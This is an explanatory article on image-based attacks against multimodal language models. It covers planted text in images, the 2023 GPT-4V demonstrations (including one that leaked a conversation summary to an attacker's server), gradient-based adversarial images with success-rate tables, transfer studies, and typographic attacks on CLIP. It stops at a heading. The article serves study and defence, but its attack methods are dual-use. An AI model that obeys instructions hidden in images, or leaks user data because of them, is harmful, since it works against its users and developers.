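# Image-based attacks on multimodal language models, from simple commands to sabotage and misinformation

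## How language models read images, and the warning of 2023

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text together and answers in text. It is the most common kind of multimodal model, meaning a model that accepts more than one type of input. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all process images, and people use them to describe photographs, read charts and scanned pages, and operate computers from screenshots. An image-based attack uses the content of an image to steer such a model. That content may be words that anyone can read, words too faint for a person to notice, or small pixel changes that form no words.

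The business press began covering image-based attacks on language models in 2023, soon after OpenAI added image input to GPT-4 and called the new version GPT-4V. The technology news site VentureBeat warned companies that these attacks could range from simple commands to industrial sabotage and widespread misinformation. Attacks that use simple commands follow almost directly from how a language model takes in images.

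### From pixels to tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and similar content gets similar lists. Images must be converted into the same form. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, divides the systems that do this into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two.

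Before any of these parts processes a picture, the provider's software may resize it. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for the Claude models, sets a limit of 2,576 pixels on the longer side for recent models, so a photograph of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels shrinks to 2,576 by 1,449. OpenAI's developer guide describes a similar step for GPT-6 Astra. The "high" setting reduces a picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels to 1,600 by 1,600, while the default setting keeps almost every picture at its original size. The model can therefore receive a different version of the picture from the one the user sees, and some attackers have learned to exploit this difference. Claude also receives no metadata with an image, and OpenAI's models process neither the metadata nor the original file name, so whatever the file recorded about its author or source does not reach the model.

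The software then cuts the picture into square patches. Claude's patches measure 28 by 28 pixels. Dividing the picture's width and height by 28, rounding each result up, and multiplying the two gives the number of visual tokens. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels gives 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. Recent OpenAI models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels.

The vision encoder, a part of the model, then turns the image into lists of numbers the language part can use. Vo explains that it flattens each patch into a row of pixel values and multiplies that row by a learned matrix, which yields one vector per patch. A transformer, the network design also used in language models, then compares the patches with one another, so that each vector reflects both its own patch and the whole picture. Some models compress the result. Google's Gemma 3 cuts pictures of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches. According to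 *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it then averages neighbouring patches until 256 tokens remain, one for each block of 56 by 56 pixels. Among other open models, LLaVA-1.5 keeps all 576 of its patches, while InternVL3.5 merges 1,024 into 256, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026).

The last step is projection. The encoder's vectors do not have the right length for the language model, and a small trained component converts them. In LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, that component was at first a single matrix. If Z is the encoder's output for an image and W the trained matrix, the language model receives H = W·Z, and every vector in H has as many dimensions as the embedding of a word. The software then joins the converted image tokens to the text tokens in one row. In the notation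 of *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), the input is

X = [ṽ₁, …, ṽₘ, t₁, …, tₙ]

where each ṽ is a projected piece of the image and each t a piece of text. From this row the model predicts its answer one token at a time, and each prediction depends on everything that came before, pictures included.

Flamingo, an earlier design, differs from this plan by keeping the image out of the token sequence and giving the language model access to it through additional layers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the architecture of their commercial models, but both count image patches as tokens that take up space in the model's input, which is consistent with the common design.

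### One stream for instructions and data

Nothing in the row X marks which tokens are commands and which are data. Conventional software can keep the two apart. A well-written database program, for example, sends its commands by one route and a customer's name by another, so a name that looks like a command does no harm. A language model receives both by the same route. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested a range of text models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating them. It conjectures that larger models and more training data are unlikely to supply one. *ASIDE* (2025) points out that developers mark the difference indirectly, through the wording of the prompt or through special tokens. It proposes changing the architecture to rotate the embeddings of all data, so that the model can tell from its first layer which tokens it may execute.

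The special tokens work as role labels. One marks the developer's instructions, another the user's message, and a third the output of a tool such as a web browser. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much these labels affect a model's internal processing. They wrapped identical passages in different labels, so that small classifiers trained on the model's internal numbers could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the classifiers to an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's words, so style outweighed the label. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion of roles was lowest and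 70% where it was highest.

In the same study, Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page. All but one of the current models they tested followed it in 0–2% of attempts, and the exception followed it in 26%. The researchers attribute this resistance largely to training on familiar attacks, which would leave the models vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. They tested only text, so applying their result to images is an inference, but a reasonable one for models that process image tokens through the same layers as words.

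Some vision-language models mark the start and end of each image, but these markers cannot settle whether the model should act on words inside the image, because users often want it to. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), which announced image input, gives the example of a parent who photographs a child's mathematics homework and circles the problem. A model that ignored the instructions in that picture would be useless to the parent. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog, made the general point in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (2023). He called language models "gullible" and added that they have to remain so, because their usefulness comes from following what people give them.

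### The vocabulary of attacks

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model reads so that it follows them instead of its user or developer. In direct prompt injection, the user places the instructions, as when a customer uploads a picture whose text tells a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user places them in material that the model fetches or that others show it. For example, a job applicant might hide text in a scanned résumé that tells a recruiter's model to praise the applicant.

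A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a model that refuses a typed request may comply when shown a screenshot of it. Jailbreaks overlap with prompt injections, but an injected instruction doesn't have to defeat the model's refusals, because it may ask for something harmless that the user didn't want.

To make an adversarial image, an attacker calculates small changes to the pixels that cause a model to misread the picture or obey it, even though the image contains no readable instruction. For example, a model may report a cat in a photograph that any person would still recognize as a dog. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), explains that vision encoders are vulnerable partly because developers often reuse an encoder pre-trained on images alone, which still has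 its known weaknesses.

How an attacker can do such a calculation depends on their access to the model. Someone who downloads LLaVA and inspects its internal numbers has white-box access, while a user of ChatGPT's website, who sees only the answers, has black-box access. Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 research works on attacks and vulnerabilities, of which 36 assumed black-box access, 16 assumed white-box access, and the rest were in between or mixed. Images or video were involved in 58 of the 65. Only 14 mainly aimed to control the model's behaviour, the category that includes prompt injection. Most of the others aimed at wrong answers or jailbreaks.

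An agent is a model that can act through tools, such as a browser, a file system or a robot's controls. A chatbot that reads images can describe a hotel's booking page, but an agent can also click "Book".

### Where images come in

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022 and gave outsiders early access from March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety report released with the model, describes one of the first users, Be My Eyes, which builds tools for people who are blind or have low vision. By September 2023, its 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day of photographs from their phones. Photographs of the physical world were therefore among the first images the model handled in large numbers. OpenAI began rolling out image input to ChatGPT users on 25 September 2023.

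Agents that look at screens followed in 2024, when Anthropic released a demonstration of Computer Use, which lets Claude operate a desktop computer using screenshots. Willison reported in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had misled it with a web page that simply asked it to download and run a program. In 2025 OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in. Willison complained that the launch gave few details about prompt injection, and OpenAI's head of information security later wrote publicly about the risk. By October 2026 such abilities were ordinary features of paid products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list a new model on 26 October, GPT-6.1 Terra, for tasks including visual reasoning and computer use, and a feature on 27 October that lets ChatGPT search a user's iCloud mail and change calendar entries.

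Each of these steps gave more people a chance to put a picture in front of a model.

| Way in | How the image reaches the model | Who could plant it |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | A user attaches a picture to a conversation | The user, or whoever made a picture that the user passes on in good faith |
| Image on a web page | The software fetches a page, or a picture by its address | The site's owner, an advertiser, anyone who can post there |
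| Screenshot by an agent | The agent captures the screen to decide where to click or type | Anyone whose content is on the screen, including the sender of an email |
| Scanned document | An office system passes pages to the model as pictures | An applicant, a supplier, a claimant, anyone who submits paperwork |
| Picture in a code repository | A coding agent opens a diagram, or a screenshot in a bug report | A contributor, the author of a borrowed package, a stranger who reports a bug |
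| Camera frame | A phone, robot or vehicle sends its view of the surroundings | Anyone who can put a sign, sticker or screen in view |

When an image is uploaded, the attacker is often the user, and the harm comes mostly from what the model can produce for that person. The other rows describe indirect injection, where the user is the victim and may never look at the picture. A picture at a web address is harder to check because whoever controls the server can replace it after somebody has checked it. Large numbers of images also make checking harder. Anthropic accepts up to 600 images in one request to most of its models, and OpenAI accepts up to 1,500. Claude also keeps access to every image from earlier in a conversation, so a planted picture can still have an effect after the user has moved to another question.

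The table shows only opportunities for attack. For example, a stranger may be able to hang a poster in front of a delivery robot's camera, but the table doesn't show whether the robot's model would read the poster, act on it, or control anything that could do harm.

### The demonstrations behind the warning

The VentureBeat article drew on Willison's post of 14 October 2023, which collects demonstrations that others had posted in the days after the release. Meet Patel had shared a white image with a line of text telling the model to stop describing the image and say hello. When the user asked for a description, GPT-4V replied with the greeting. Riley Goodside's image looked like a blank white square but contained off-white text. When Goodside asked what was written there, the model replied that it did not know and mentioned a sale at Sephora, a chain of cosmetics shops. Daniel Feldman tried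 a similar trick with a résumé, a file that a recruiter could receive from any applicant. The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image* presented his example as a sign of how real attacks might look.

Rehberger's demonstration was the serious one. His picture showed a cartoon robot with instructions in its speech bubbles. They led GPT-4V to write a link to an image on Rehberger's server and include a summary of the conversation in the link. His video showed the summary arriving in the server's log. The user had only uploaded a picture. Willison wrote that this surprised him, because Rehberger had reported the underlying weakness to OpenAI in April and Willison had assumed the company would block it. The flaw lay as much in the chat program, which loaded pictures from any address, as in the model.

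Each of these cases is a screenshot or a video of one success, with no count of failures and no comparison between models. They prove that GPT-4V could follow instructions in a picture against the user's wishes, and that private text could leave a conversation as a result. They do not show how often this would happen, or whether it would happen on later systems.

VentureBeat went further, telling businesses that attackers could embed commands and malicious code in images "and the model will comply", with consequences from fraud to operational sabotage. It also said that language models have no defence against image-based attacks. The article cited Willison's post, a consultant's opinion that prompt injection threatens models used in driving, medical diagnosis and surveillance, and a study that had found 31 applications vulnerable to prompt injection. None of these sources demonstrated sabotage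 or mass misinformation, and the article offered no experiment on either. Its closing sentence mentions industrial sabotage as a possible goal of attackers, but the article does not name a plant or machine, or explain how an attacker could reach one through a model.

The article was too pessimistic in claiming that GPT-4V had no way to sanitise an image before encoding it. OpenAI's system card, published weeks earlier, describes a check that runs images through text-recognition software and scores any text for forbidden content. OpenAI had also turned a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots to test whether image input made old jailbreaks work again. It reported meeting its internal target of a 100% refusal rate on screenshots of a set of prompts that the model should refuse. These measures address users who photograph a forbidden request, but they do much less against the images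 in Willison's post, because a line about a sale at Sephora breaks no content rule. The card discusses only attacks in which the user supplies the image, not those in which a third party plants one for someone else's model.

The card discusses misinformation, but in a different sense from VentureBeat's. OpenAI was concerned that people would use GPT-4V to write persuasive text to go with a picture, and it cited earlier research in which people more readily believed statements, true or false, that came with an image. That scenario involves no attack on the model, which does what its user asks. Outside testers also found that GPT-4V was inconsistent at recognising disinformation in pictures, and OpenAI advised against using it to check whether something is true. OpenAI wrote that a proper assessment of the risk would have to consider who is acting, how widely the material travels, and safeguards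 such as watermarks, none of which VentureBeat had considered.

### Five levels of severity

"From simple commands to industrial sabotage" covers outcomes that call for very different evidence. A scale of five levels keeps them apart.

1. A changed answer. The model misdescribes an image or gives a wrong judgement about it, for instance by reporting a different product from the one in the photograph.
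2. An unwanted instruction followed. The model does what the image asks in place of what its user or developer asked, as with Patel's greeting.
3. A harmful action through a tool. The model sends data out, deletes a file, makes a purchase or runs a program.
4. Physical or process damage. A robot, vehicle or industrial process moves or changes state in a way that hurts people, breaks equipment or spoils production.
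5. False beliefs spread among many people. A large number of people come to believe something untrue because of what a model told them or published.

Patel's and Goodside's images belong at level 2. Rehberger's barely reaches level 3, because the "tool" was only the chat program's ability to load pictures. Willison's post includes no examples of level 4 or 5.

The levels are in rough order, but a higher number doesn't always mean a higher cost. A leaked password at level 3 can be more expensive than a dented robot at level 4. An attack can also skip levels. A single changed answer could produce false beliefs on a large scale if enough people received and trusted it. The two highest levels depend more than the others on things outside the model. Damage to a process requires that the model be connected to the equipment and that any safety devices between them fail. Mass false belief requires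 an audience, and a test that records only the model's output cannot detect it.

Attacks at the lowest level are hard to confirm because models also give wrong answers without any attacker. One tester of the Be My Eyes service complained that the model had "very confidently" told them about a dish that was not on the menu. OpenAI's testers found that when they showed GPT-4V several flags and asked it to recommend a state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first. Researchers who attribute a changed answer to an attack therefore have to show how the same model handles the unaltered image.

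## Laboratory experiments with altered pixels

In experiments with adversarial images, researchers ask a model the same question with the original picture and with the altered one, then compare the answers. They had tested image classifiers, programs that assign each picture one label from a fixed list, in this way for a decade before several groups applied the method to language models in 2023. An altered image can at worst make a classifier give a wrong label, but a language model can write any sentence, so the same technique could now produce insults, false facts or commands for other software.

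### Computing an adversarial image

An attacker first chooses an objective, usually a text that the model should write. For any picture and question, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and someone with white-box access can calculate it. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated assuming the model has already written the ones before it. If each token in a ten-token answer has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 35%. This is one reason why long exact answers are harder to force than a few opening words.

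The perturbation budget, written ε, sets how far any value in the picture may move. If x is the original picture, x′ the altered one, t the user's text and y the answer the attacker wants, the task is to

maximise P(y | t, x′), with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

A colour picture stores three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8, or about 3% of the full range, in either direction, so a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels has 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 values. With up to 17 permitted settings for each, the number of possible pictures within the budget has more than 400,000 digits.

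Nobody could try every possible change to the picture, but the gradient makes that unnecessary. For each of the picture's 338,688 values, the gradient lists how much the probability of the target answer would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. A computer with access to the model's internal numbers can calculate the whole list in one backward pass through the model. It then changes the picture slightly to make the target answer more likely, calculates a new gradient, and repeats.

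The standard version of this procedure is projected gradient descent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, write it for vision-language models in essentially this form:

xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α · sign(∇P(y | t, xₖ))]

Here xₖ is the picture after k steps, ∇P is the gradient and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every value moves up or down by the same amount. The projection Π returns any value outside the permitted range to the nearest end of that range. For example, if a value starts at 120, has an upper limit of 128 and rises by one at each step, the ninth step takes it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128.

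Wang and colleagues could not make the open model LLaVA produce exact sentences with this basic version, so they replaced the abrupt projection with a smooth function and chose steps more adaptively. Their version produced the chosen sentence in about 90% of cases on four open models. Their jailbreak results show why comparison with the unaltered picture matters. LLaVA complied with 43% of one set of harmful requests when the picture was unaltered and 97% when it was altered at 4/255. Compliance by Phi3, another of the four, rose from under 1% to almost 100%.

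An attacker can also target the vision encoder alone, altering one picture so that its embedding is close to that of another and the model describes a tank as an ambulance, for example. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) tested this on 1,000 random pairs of photographs and four small open models, in which the encoder made up at most 18% of the model. At a budget of about 13/255, the attack spoiled the description of the original picture in at least 93% of cases on every model. It produced a description of the other picture much less often, in 2% of cases on Phi-3.5-Vision and 41% on Granite-Vision, and budgets up to four times as large never raised this rate above about 47% on any model. A success rate for "fooling" a model therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the attacker needed a particular wrong answer or would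 accept any.

### Why text is harder to search

Text can't be changed in steps as small as moving a pixel value from 120 to 121. An attacker can swap "dog" for "cat", but no token lies 3% of the way between them. A program can use the gradient to find promising swaps, but it then has to test whole tokens one after another. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares the two search spaces. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels occupies 32 tokens in the open model MiniGPT-4 and has about 10^362,507 possible forms. A text of 32 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has at most 10^128. In the paper's experiment, the search through text needed about twelve times as much computation as the search through pixels and still got less close to the objective.

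Language models can also be attacked through text, but weak search methods often fail to find a working attack. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that two existing search methods made Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic output, produce it in at most 8% of attempts. To find out whether the model was robust or the methods were weak, they built test cases on the older model GPT-2 where brute force had already shown that a working text existed. The better method found one in only 11% of these cases. The researchers conjectured that stronger searches through text would eventually succeed, and a stronger method appeared within months.

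Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, compared their altered pictures with that newer method. Against LLaVA, the text method achieved jailbreaks in 82% of attempts, not far behind the 92% for pictures at 8/255. Pictures had a much larger advantage when the goal was to make the model write one exact sentence, succeeding in 99% of attempts, compared with 13.5% for text. They were also better concealed, because they still resembled the originals, while the text strings were obvious nonsense.

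### The experiments of 2023

The four groups that applied the method to language models in 2023 all worked with open models and white-box access. Carlini and colleagues used MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter because GPT-4's image input and Google's Gemini were not yet publicly available. They started from images of random noise and searched for changes that would make the model begin its reply with a toxic phrase. Every attempt succeeded on all three models.

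Carlini and colleagues set no tight limit on how much the pictures could change, but they measured the changes. LLaVA needed the smallest. They describe it as ten times more vulnerable than the other models, although the averages they report differ only by a factor of 3 to 4.5. They counted a reply as toxic if it contained the target insult anywhere, a loose rule that would also count a reply in which the model took the insult back. The experiment showed that a determined search could defeat every picture-reading model they tried. Because the starting pictures were noise, it could not show that an ordinary photograph would still look ordinary afterwards.

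Qi and colleagues tested whether a single image could undo a model's refusals in general. They altered a photograph of a panda to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. They then showed the model the altered photograph with each of 40 harmful requests, most of which had little to do with those sentences, and inspected ten answers to each request by hand. When each pixel value could change by at most 16/255 of its range, compliance rose from 50% to 80% for requests about violence and crime, and from 26% to 62% for requests for hateful text about particular groups. Compliance with requests for disinformation rose only from 49% to 59%, but it reached 91% when the researchers removed the limit. The altered photograph had evidently made the model more willing to do harm in general. The model's refusals were not strong to begin with, since it met about half of the requests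 in two of the four categories when shown the unaltered photograph.

Bailey and colleagues wanted finer control over the output of the model they attacked, a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. They tried to make it write an exact sentence with a link to a malicious site, copy the user's message into a command that would email it to the attacker, comply with harmful requests, and answer as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. For the first two goals, they tested each picture with 1,000 user messages that they had not used to compute it.

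| Perturbation budget | Exact sentence | Leaked message | Jailbreak | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |

The first three attacks hardly worked when pixel changes were limited to 2/255, but worked most of the time at 4/255. Without a limit, however, the success rate for jailbreaks fell to 64%. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to repeat the expected opening words without going on to answer.

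The false-belief attack did more than make the model repeat a claim, since the model also told a user that the Tiber runs beside the tower. But the attack needed changes to the image that a person would easily notice, and it was tested on only 20 questions, so each answer counts for 5%. According to the paper's abstract, all four attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time with only small changes, but the false-belief attack never met both conditions at once. In the test of leaking messages, the model wrote a correct email command, but the assistant that would have carried it out was hypothetical.

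Bailey and colleagues also tried altering only one part of a picture, as an attacker might do by placing an advertisement on a page that an agent screenshots. A patch that covered 7% of the picture and stayed in a fixed position made the model produce the exact sentence in 95% of attempts. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the picture to reach a similar rate. Altered objects in front of a robot's camera raise the same difficulty, because their position in the picture changes as the camera moves.

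The fourth paper is the closest to the indirect injections that Willison and others had in mind. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) considered an unsuspecting user who gets a picture by email or from a website and asks a chatbot about it. They attacked small versions of LLaVA and PandaGPT, which also accepts sound. In one example, an altered picture made LLaVA talk like a pirate for the rest of the conversation. In another, an altered recording made PandaGPT keep mentioning Italy.

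These longer effects occur because the picture forces the model to write the attacker's instruction in its first reply. That reply becomes part of the conversation, which the model takes as input for every later answer, and the model follows the instruction as it would any other text. The method's weakness is that the user can read the instruction too.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tried two more direct methods without success. Writing the instruction visibly into the picture had no effect because neither model was good enough at reading text in images. Matching the picture's embedding to the instruction's also failed, because pictures and texts end up in different regions of the embedding space. The researchers presented their examples as proofs of concept. They reported no success rates and set no limit on how much the pictures could change.

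### Transfer to other models

All of these results depend on white-box access. Outsiders lack this access to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so they cannot calculate a gradient. Instead, they usually compute the picture on an open model and hope that it transfers to the closed one.

Bailey and colleagues found that pictures that controlled LLaVA had no effect on BLIP-2, another open model, and that pictures made for BLIP-2 had no effect on LLaVA. They then computed one picture against LLaVA and InstructBLIP at once. It made LLaVA produce the exact target sentence in 99.8% of attempts and InstructBLIP in 80.6%, but the rate on BLIP-2 was still 0%. The target sentence did become somewhat more likely on BLIP-2 during the calculation, and they took this as a sign that computing a picture against more models might work better.

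Qi and colleagues had more success, with a less demanding goal. They used an automatic classifier to measure how often a model continued 1,225 provocative prompts with toxic text. A picture made for MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic continuations on InstructBLIP from 34% to 58%, almost as much as a picture made for InstructBLIP itself. On LLaVA it raised the share only from 9% to 18%, whereas a picture made for LLaVA reached 52%. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both use Vicuna as their language model, while the LLaVA version in this test used a different one. For each pair of models, the researchers reported the most effective of several pictures.

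*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), a much larger study, tested more than 40 open models with different encoders, language parts and training data. It found that images that jailbreak models in general were extremely difficult to produce. Attacks partly transferred between models that had the same initial weights and differed only in how much further training they had received. They did not transfer between models whose connection to the encoder was trained in one stage and models where it was trained in two. The paper suggests that how the encoder's output enters the language part is critical, and that an image may offer too many degrees of freedom. With hundreds of thousands of values to adjust, the search can settle on a solution that fits only the peculiarities of one model.

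Altered images transfer far better between models when they only need to cause misrecognition. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 methods, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, that made closed models, including GPT-4o, describe a different picture from the one shown in over 90% of attempts. Both methods optimize the image against several openly available encoders at once. Authority laundering requires only this kind of misrecognition, because a model that faithfully reports what it recognizes will then state something false.

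*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers a plausible explanation for the contrast. It distinguishes attacks on the data a model receives from attacks on the representations it forms internally. Its experiment with image classifiers compared changes to the pixels with changes to the numbers at a chosen layer inside the network. Both kinds misled the classifier under attack. Changes to the pixels often misled other classifiers too, but changes to the internal numbers hardly ever did, and the few that did were mostly at the first layer, closest to the pixels. Two classifiers can both recognize a cat while representing it internally in quite different ways.

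In a vision-language model, the encoder works on pixels, but the language model receives only the projected vectors, H = W·Z. To make a tank look like an ambulance, an attacker needs features that most encoders associate with ambulances, and encoders trained on similar photographs and captions probably share many of them. But a hidden command has to be a pattern in the projected vectors that one particular language model acts on. Another model has a different W, so the same image will give it a different pattern. This explanation extends a result on classifiers to a more complicated system, but it fits both the zeros that Bailey and colleagues found and the importance of the connecting component in the study of 40 models.

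### Hidden text in commercial models

Ding and colleagues nevertheless claim in a 2026 paper to have covertly injected prompts into four closed models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini-2.5 and Claude-4.5) without access to their internals. Their method avoids the obstacle just described by turning the instruction into visual content. They lay very faint lettering over a photograph, then adjust the pixels until several open encoders represent the photograph much as they would a plain picture of the same words. The lettering and pixel changes together stay within 16/255.

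A test that removed one component of the method at a time supports this reading, indicating that the appearance of writing accounted for most of the transfer. On GPT-4o, the full method succeeded in 81% of attempts by the more lenient of two measures. The rate fell to 27% without the step that matches the photograph to a picture of the words, but only to 75% without the step that matches the photograph to the words as text.

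| Model | Caption resembles the target sentence | Wrong answer to a question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 81% | 79% |
| Claude-4.5 | 7% | 2% |

Each figure comes from 100 pictures. When the researchers repeated the caption test with 1,000 pictures on the first three models, the rates were 65%, 54% and 73%. They also adapted M-Attack and FOA-Attack to the same task. These methods reached 32% and 42% on GPT-4o, far below the 90% they achieve when the target is an ordinary photograph, so a particular sentence remains harder to transfer than a scene.

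The success rates depend on how the researchers defined success. In the caption test, the target was a sentence such as "Search ICML" (ICML is an academic conference). Another language model scored how similar the answer was to the target, and the researchers counted any score above 0.3 as a success. The average score on GPT-4o was 0.34. Even if every failed attempt scored zero, the successful ones averaged less than 0.5, well short of the exact reproduction that the paper describes as its stricter criterion. The more lenient measure compared the model's caption with its caption for a plain picture of the words. A model could pass it by reporting that the image displays the text "Search ICML", which accurately describes something a person would overlook but does not show that the model obeyed the command.

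The question test gives stronger evidence. The target answer was "None of the above", and the average scores were almost identical to the success rates, so when an attack succeeded, the model gave that answer nearly word for word. The weakest rival methods almost never produced it, so the models are unlikely to have chosen it anyway. However, the attack only had to cause a wrong answer, and Ding and colleagues did not connect any model to tools, so their results belong at the first two levels of severity. By October 2026, the makers of all four models had also replaced them with newer ones.

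### Pictures that change how a prompt is read

In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered only the picture to make the model carry out a different task from the one in the user's question. They targeted the layers of the model's language component where information from the picture and the question is combined.

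To find those layers in one version of MiniGPT-4, the researchers showed it photographs of animals and trained a small classifier at each layer to recognise the animal from the model's internal numbers. Changing "What is" to "Tell me" in the question made little difference to the classifiers' accuracy at any layer. Asking about a plant instead of an animal cut accuracy at layers 13 to 15 by about a quarter in one test, which suggests that the question's meaning begins to change the picture's representation there. The attack adjusts an image's pixels until the numbers at such layers resemble those the attacker's own question and picture would produce.

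Yang and colleagues report an average success rate of 66% across six open models, most of them from 2023, none of which was used to compute the picture it was tested on. On the most recent, Qwen2.5-VL, the rate averaged 21%, ranging from 13% to 29% depending on the set of pictures, compared with 75% for the other five. They did not report results on commercial models. For each target they also reported the source model that worked best, which an attacker could identify only by testing several.

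Two further assumptions favour the attacker. The method requires the user's exact question, which the sender of a picture would rarely know. The budget of 16/255 is also an average, with larger changes allowed in the most important parts of the picture and smaller ones elsewhere. On a standard scale of structural similarity, where identical pictures score 1, the altered pictures scored between 0.71 and 0.73. Most rival methods scored lower, but these results only weakly support the claim that the changes are imperceptible.

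It is also uncertain whether the model misread its question. The attacker always tried to make the model name an animal or object, such as a sheep, that was not in the original picture. A model that saw a sheep might mention it in reply to many different questions. A rival method that only makes the picture resemble the target picture succeeded in 41% of cases by the same measure. Some of the 66% may therefore be ordinary misrecognition, which was already known to transfer.

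### From a laboratory rate to an outsider's chances

Carlini and colleagues wrote that they wanted to measure a model's worst-case behaviour and were mostly not concerned with any particular practical attacker. White-box experiments suit this aim because one working image is enough to show that a model can be made to misbehave in a certain way. Even a long series of failures would not prove the model immune, since searches in text missed solutions that were known to exist. The 2023 experiments showed that hidden control of a vision-language model is possible, and Wang and colleagues found the same in newer open models two years later. Bailey and colleagues doubted that a remedy would come soon, because years of work on training classifiers to resist altered pixels had brought only slow progress.

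The percentages do not measure the chance that an outsider's image will work against an assistant in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the model, usually knew what kind of question would accompany the image, and delivered the pixels exactly as computed. An outsider may not know which model a product uses, what the user will ask, or how the provider's software will shrink the image before the model receives it.

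Laboratory conditions most closely match those of a real attack when a company has built its product on an open model, because an attacker can download the same model and compute the altered image much as the researchers did. Zini and colleagues point out that a shared image encoder may be enough, since their attack does not involve the language part of the model. For closed models, the success rates from Ding and colleagues are the closest estimate of an outsider's chance of success, but they apply to getting a few chosen words into an answer.

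Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that even unreliable attacks matter once a system is in wide use. If each picture had a 2% chance of success, the lowest figure in the results for Claude-4.5, and the attempts were independent, 50 pictures would give a 64% chance of at least one success. But nobody has shown that the attempts are independent. A model that withstands one picture may well withstand others made in the same way, and testing that would require repeated attempts on the same system in ordinary use.

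## Demonstrations with written instructions in images

Anyone who can type words onto a picture can attempt an attack with written instructions. The attacker doesn't need gradients or a copy of the model, because the model can read the words directly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues could not get written instructions to work in 2023, because the small open models they attacked were poor at reading text in images. Developers have made models much better at this because users want them to handle receipts, forms and screenshots, but every improvement also helps attackers.

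The attacker still has to hide the words. A model reads large, high-contrast letters best, but so does the person who might notice them.

### Paper labels and OpenAI's CLIP

The effect is older than chatbots that accept images. In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its embedding with the embedding of each possible label and picking the closest label, without generating any text. LLaVA and several other vision-language models later used CLIP's vision encoder.

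Two months after the announcement, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) described units inside CLIP that respond to an idea in whatever form it appears. According to OpenAI's summary, one unit responded to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", so adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. CLIP also mistook an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note for an iPod, in an example reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

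OpenAI called attacks that use written text in images "typographic attacks" and noted that they require only pen and paper. Other researchers have since used printed signs to attack robots.

The note on the apple changes what CLIP recognises, which is the first level of severity. The note contains no instruction, and CLIP could not follow one because it only chooses among labels. A language model connected to such an encoder can also follow instructions written in an image. According to The Decoder, OpenAI considered the weakness a peculiarity of CLIP and attributed it to joint training on text and images. By 2026, many models had been trained this way.

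### Faint text in photographs

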